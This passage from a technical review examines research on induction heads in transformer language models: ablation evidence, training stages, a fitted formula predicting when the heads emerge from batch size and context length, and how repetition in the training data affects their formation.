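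$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(a)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(a))\, k_{j-1} .$$

Training sets the number $a$, and $\sigma(a)$ lies between 0 and 1. With smeared keys, a head can match the preceding token without a previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than usual. This agrees with the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, in which a perfect first layer shortened the time before the phase change. The smeared-key result shows that access to the preceding token's key is enough to produce the sudden improvement, although heads other than induction heads could also use it.

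The most direct evidence comes from removing heads. For each head in the small models, the researchers recorded all the attention patterns, set the head's output to zero, and ran the model again with the recorded patterns held fixed. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. For most other heads, removing the head even raised the in-context learning score, probably because the model then relied on context for tokens it could otherwise have predicted without it. This method understates the importance of previous-token heads because they act mainly by shaping the attention patterns that the method holds fixed.

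Redwood Research tested how closely the heads of a two-layer attention-only model follow the textbook circuit, as its researcher Adam Scherlis describes in a comment published with the paper. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. The solvable models therefore describe the previous-token head almost completely but the induction head only in part.

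Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence as follows.

| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | They account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for the large models included no ablations and only 14 or 15 saved versions from each training run. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random strings and also did more abstract work. One helped with translation by attending to the other-language version of the word that should come next. Another attended to earlier examples of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal, with about 65% of its attention on the right positions. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do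 more than literal copying, but they can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from these heads.

The circuit also works differently in some language models. In GPT-2, an earlier head appears to find previous copies of the current token and retrieve their positions, and a later head attends one position further on. The solvable models have a previous-token head instead, so their training equations don't describe this version.

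### Few-shot learning

The phrase "in-context learning" often refers to few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task and one more for the model to solve. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, the loss at later tokens, so their results don't establish which heads are responsible for few-shot performance.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples in the prompt demonstrate. They removed each kind of head from 12 language models and found that few-shot performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training.

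The two studies can both be right, because ordinary passages contain many repeated names and phrases that an induction head can complete, while a few-shot prompt may require an answer that appears nowhere in it. But the result weakens the argument that induction heads must explain most in-context learning in large models because they do so in small ones. It also limits what the item-label task can explain, since a network can solve that task by copying a label, even though it looks like few-shot learning. The solvable models also do not show how an induction head might later become a function-vector head.

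### The order of the stages

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the training of a language model small enough to measure in detail, with two attention-only layers, eight heads per layer and about 3 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, in 50,000 updates.

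Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages without looking for particular circuits. They estimated the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, throughout training and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum falls roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. For a single weight $w$, the loss $w^2$ gives $\lambda = 1/2$, and the flatter loss $w^4$ gives $\lambda = 1/4$. The theory behind the estimate applies only at minima, so Hoogland and colleagues also measured the model's predictions and attention directly.

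| Updates | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which tokens usually follow each other |
| 900 to 6,500 | It starts to use positions and learns common runs of three and four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |

They found no notable change after that. The estimated coefficient showed the same first four stages in all five training runs, which used different seeds. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses these stages to describe how individual heads develop, and its second stage includes skip n-grams, which leave gaps between tokens.

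Bietti and colleagues expected the same order on the trigger task, with the model learning fixed bigram statistics before copying. However, they relied on a feed-forward layer for the fixed statistics, and this language model has no feed-forward layer.

Hoogland and colleagues compare their sequence of stages to the one Edelman and colleagues observed for Markov chains, but the two match less closely than the shared word "bigram" suggests. The language model's early bigrams are facts about English stored in its weights, while the Markov-chain bigram predictor counts transitions in the context. The language model's counterpart to that predictor is the induction head, which comes last. The measurements don't show whether the model first goes through a stage of counting single tokens in the context, which would correspond to the unigram plateau.

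Plateaus may still have a similar cause. A model that predicts as well as possible from the current token alone resembles the near-stationary points that Varre and colleagues found, although their theorem covers models that count in context, not models that use stored statistics.

### The order of the layers

In the small language model, attention to the previous token sharpened before the induction heads' prefix-matching scores rose. This is consistent with the equations of Muşat and colleagues. They derived that the weights for matching grow before those for previous-token attention, but in the same equations the previous-token attention pattern sharpens first.

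Testing the prediction properly would require measuring the weights. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly the second-layer heads read from directions that the first-layer heads write to. Between the heads that would form the induction circuit, this connection began to grow in the second stage, well before the induction heads' attention patterns appeared. This is consistent with matching starting early, but the measure doesn't separate matching from other ways the heads could interact. Olsson and colleagues also tracked a weight-based measure of matching during training, but they weighted it by how closely each earlier head already resembled a previous-token head, so it can't show matching that develops before such a head exists.

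Previous-token attention may have had another use at first, as in the 4-gram task of Wang and colleagues. Some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token in the second stage, when the model was learning common sequences of three and four tokens. Nobody has yet established which of the three strengths grows first in a language model.

### A formula for when the heads form

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) asked whether the training settings alone determine when induction heads appear. Their main model was a two-layer version of GPT-2 with 50 million parameters. They trained copies on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per update) from 4 to 512 and the context length $C$ from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also trained versions with 125 and 350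 million parameters, and added six published Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

For each model they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over the course of training and fitted three connected straight lines to the curve. The heads "emerge" where the first line meets the second. Contexts of 16 tokens or fewer produced no induction heads. A regression on the other 35 models gave the number of updates until emergence:

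$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}} .$$

Each update uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens until emergence is $e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$. Larger batches and longer contexts therefore reduce the number of updates needed but increase the number of tokens. At a batch size of 16, emergence takes about 10,000 updates and 21 million tokens with a context of 128 tokens, and about 2,800 updates and 46 million tokens with a context of 1,024.

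The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers contain the factor $BC$, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million. A harder test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. In five such tests, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, which is still very good for two variables.

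Model size had no detectable effect. This agrees with the three-strength equations, which contain context length but not network width. Above 410 million parameters, however, the evidence comes from three Pythia models, all trained with the same batch size and context length.

Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three random seeds. The table compares the geometric mean of the observed emergence times with the formula.

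| Batch size | Context length | Updates observed | Updates from formula | Tokens observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The benefit of lengthening the context shrinks within this range. Going from 64 to 256 tokens cut the number of updates to a third, but going from 1,024 to 2,048 saved only about 11%, whereas the formula predicts 35%. Larger batches show the same pattern. A single power law is a useful summary of the data but probably doesn't extrapolate well to much longer contexts.

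The formula also doesn't transfer well to the earlier studies. Hoogland and colleagues used batches of 100 and contexts of 1,024, for which the formula gives about 1,400 updates, but their induction heads began to form at about 8,500. For the small models of Olsson and colleagues, it gives about 0.4 billion tokens instead of the observed 1 to 3 billion. The learning rate for those models rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which could explain part of the delay. The constant $e^{13.26}$ evidently depends on training details that the formula omits.

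A model that forms induction heads earlier in training doesn't necessarily end up better. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed amount of training text, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. With larger batches, induction heads formed after fewer updates, but the final loss was higher.

### The conflict over context length

Muşat and colleagues proved that the time until an induction head forms grows as the square of the context length. A context eight times as long should therefore require 64 times as many updates, but according to the language-model formula, it requires 3.6 times fewer.

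Part of the discrepancy comes from where each model makes predictions. The network of Muşat and colleagues makes one prediction per sequence, with all $N$ item-label pairs in view. A language model predicts every token, and its early predictions in each sequence involve only a short context, however long the full context is. The effect of this difference is easy to estimate. In the solvable model, the early gradient for matching is about $1/(2N^2)$. If the network also had to make a prediction after each smaller number of pairs $n$, the average gradient would be roughly

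$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2n^2} \approx \frac{0.8}{N} .$$

The waiting time would then grow in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$. The easy early predictions would train most of the circuit. This removes much of the conflict, but longer contexts would still cause a delay.

Repetition can offset more of the difficulty that a longer context adds. In the solvable task, the pair that answers the query appears once and every extra pair is a distraction, but longer passages of ordinary text also contain more repetition. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, about 1.2% of tokens complete a repeated pair in passages of 64 tokens, compared with 6.3% in passages of 1,024. Muşat and colleagues suggest that clusters of related items might shorten the "effective" context length.

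The solvable model also uses exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, so the batch size shouldn't affect the number of updates it needs. In the language models, increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 made induction heads form after about a third as many updates. Noise must therefore have caused much of the delay with smaller batches. A longer context also reduces this noise, because each update averages over more tokens. Optimizers such as AdamW compensate for small but consistent gradients, so a weak signal is mainly a problem when the noise is large relative to it.

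Aoyama and colleagues attribute the earlier emergence mainly to the number of tokens per update. If that were the only cause, batch size and context length would have the same exponent. In the main fit, the exponent is 0.37 for batch size and 0.62 for context length, which suggests that longer contexts also help in some other way. The fit to the six repeated settings gives 0.47 and 0.59, so the size of this extra benefit is uncertain.

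Once these benefits run out, longer contexts may slow learning because they are harder to search. Zucchet and colleagues found that longer contexts delayed learning in an associative-recall task, where the model has to retrieve one relevant item. In some language-model runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction heads also seemed to form later at the longest lengths. Aoyama and colleagues say they don't know whether this reversal is systematic or whether harder retrieval causes it.

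So the language-model results show that the theorem's quadratic law shouldn't be applied to ordinary pretraining, but they don't refute the theorem, which is about a different task. A sharper comparison would train language models with the loss on only the last token, or lengthen the context while keeping the number of tokens per update fixed. With the second change, the formula predicts that a context eight times as long would reduce the number of updates needed by about 40%.

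### The role of repetition

The solvable models imply that induction heads form faster when the context more often contains the answer. Aoyama and colleagues first tested this by selecting fixed-length passages of natural text so that 30% to 100% contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. At 30%, no induction head formed. Above that, a larger share of passages with repeats produced stronger heads, whose scores rose more steeply.

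It didn't have a significant effect on when the rise began, though the single-layer model of Zucchet and colleagues predicts an earlier start as well. The measured correlation (−0.64) was in the predicted direction, but it came from only seven settings, which are too few to distinguish a weak effect from none.

A second experiment separated two aspects of repetition. "Frequency" is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. "Reliability" is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence a, b, c, d, e, f, a, b, e, f, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second a is again followed by b, and the second e by f, but the second b is followed by e instead of c, and the second f ends the sequence, so the reliability is 0.5.

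The researchers generated sequences of 64 tokens from the bigram statistics of web text and imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each. They trained 60 models, one for each combination. The best prefix-matching score at the end of training closely followed a smooth function of the two values. The function equals one half when

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378} .$$

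If half the tokens are repeats, the required reliability is about 0.20. If only 1% are, it is about 0.89.

Reliability matters more than frequency. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, yet the first setting produced strong induction heads and the second produced none. The explanation may be that the value of copying rises faster than its reliability. If the fixed bigram statistics give the earlier successor a 1% chance, a model that knows copying is right 90% of the time can lower its loss by 3.8 nats per repeat. If copying is right only 10% of the time, the improvement is 0.14 nats. Multiplied by the frequencies, the possible gain per token is 0.38 nats in the first setting and 0.13 in the second.

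This boundary doesn't describe natural text. Even if every token were a repeat, the equation would require a reliability of 0.156 for induction heads to form. The web text averages only 0.07 in passages of 64 tokens and 0.14 in passages of 1,024, but models trained on it at both lengths form induction heads. The artificial data have the same rates for all tokens, while natural repetition is probably less even. A surname may be followed by the same token almost every time, while "the" rarely is, and these reliable cases are lost in an average. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether uniform rates are a sensible imitation of language.

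The boundary may also partly reflect the length of training, since each model trained on only a billion tokens. In the solvable models, a weak reward for copying delays the circuit's formation but need not prevent it. Longer runs near the boundary could distinguish delayed formation from a true threshold.

A third experiment also used artificial bigram statistics. The researchers varied whether each token depended on the one before it, whether tokens fell into categories with similar successors, and whether token frequencies followed a uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian distribution. With both frequency and reliability at 0.1, no induction heads formed. With both at 0.9, they formed whenever successive tokens depended on each other, regardless of the other two properties. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, they formed only when token frequencies were Zipfian and tokens fell into categories.

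Dependence between successive tokens may not be necessary. On some highly repetitive data without it, models still completed repeated pairs well, even though their prefix-matching scores stayed low. They may have copied in a way that the prefix-matching score doesn't detect.

### Abruptness

The phase change is sudden compared with the whole of training, covering perhaps 1% to 2% of the run in the larger models of Olsson and colleagues. Compared with the training before it, however, it is much less sudden than in the solvable models. In the small model of Hoogland and colleagues, the induction-head stage began after 8,500 updates and lasted just as long, whereas in Reddy's three-parameter formula the loss collapses in about a tenth of the time before the collapse.

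These two durations aren't strictly comparable, because the stage boundaries come from the local learning coefficient and not from the loss. The larger models' checkpoints are too far apart to resolve the question, since they are separated by a factor of two in training time. If the difference is real, it may arise because natural text mixes many kinds of repetition. The model could learn each kind in a sharp transition at a slightly different time, which would make the overall change look gradual.

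The choice of measure also affects how sudden the change appears. When Aoyama and colleagues tested a model on completing repeated random pairs, the average rank of the correct token improved before accuracy did, because accuracy doesn't change when the correct token moves from last place to second. The change can be almost invisible in the total loss, as in the 4-gram task of Wang and colleagues. The induction bump in language models is also small, and as in the solvable models, one has to measure copying separately to see most of it.

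### Predictions without a clear test

Two results from the synthetic tasks have no clear counterpart in these measurements. One is that in-context learning fades on the item-label task. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the in-context learning score stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. This suggests that using context continues to improve predictions on ordinary text, perhaps because such text always contains names and phrases too rare to memorize. But the score covers every use of context, so it could stay constant while other mechanisms gradually replaced literal copying.

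The other result is that, in the model of Wang and colleagues, smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before the model improves but barely change how long the improvement takes. The language-model studies here varied the random seed, batch size, context length and data, but not the scale of the initial weights. Testing this on a two-layer language model would take little compute.
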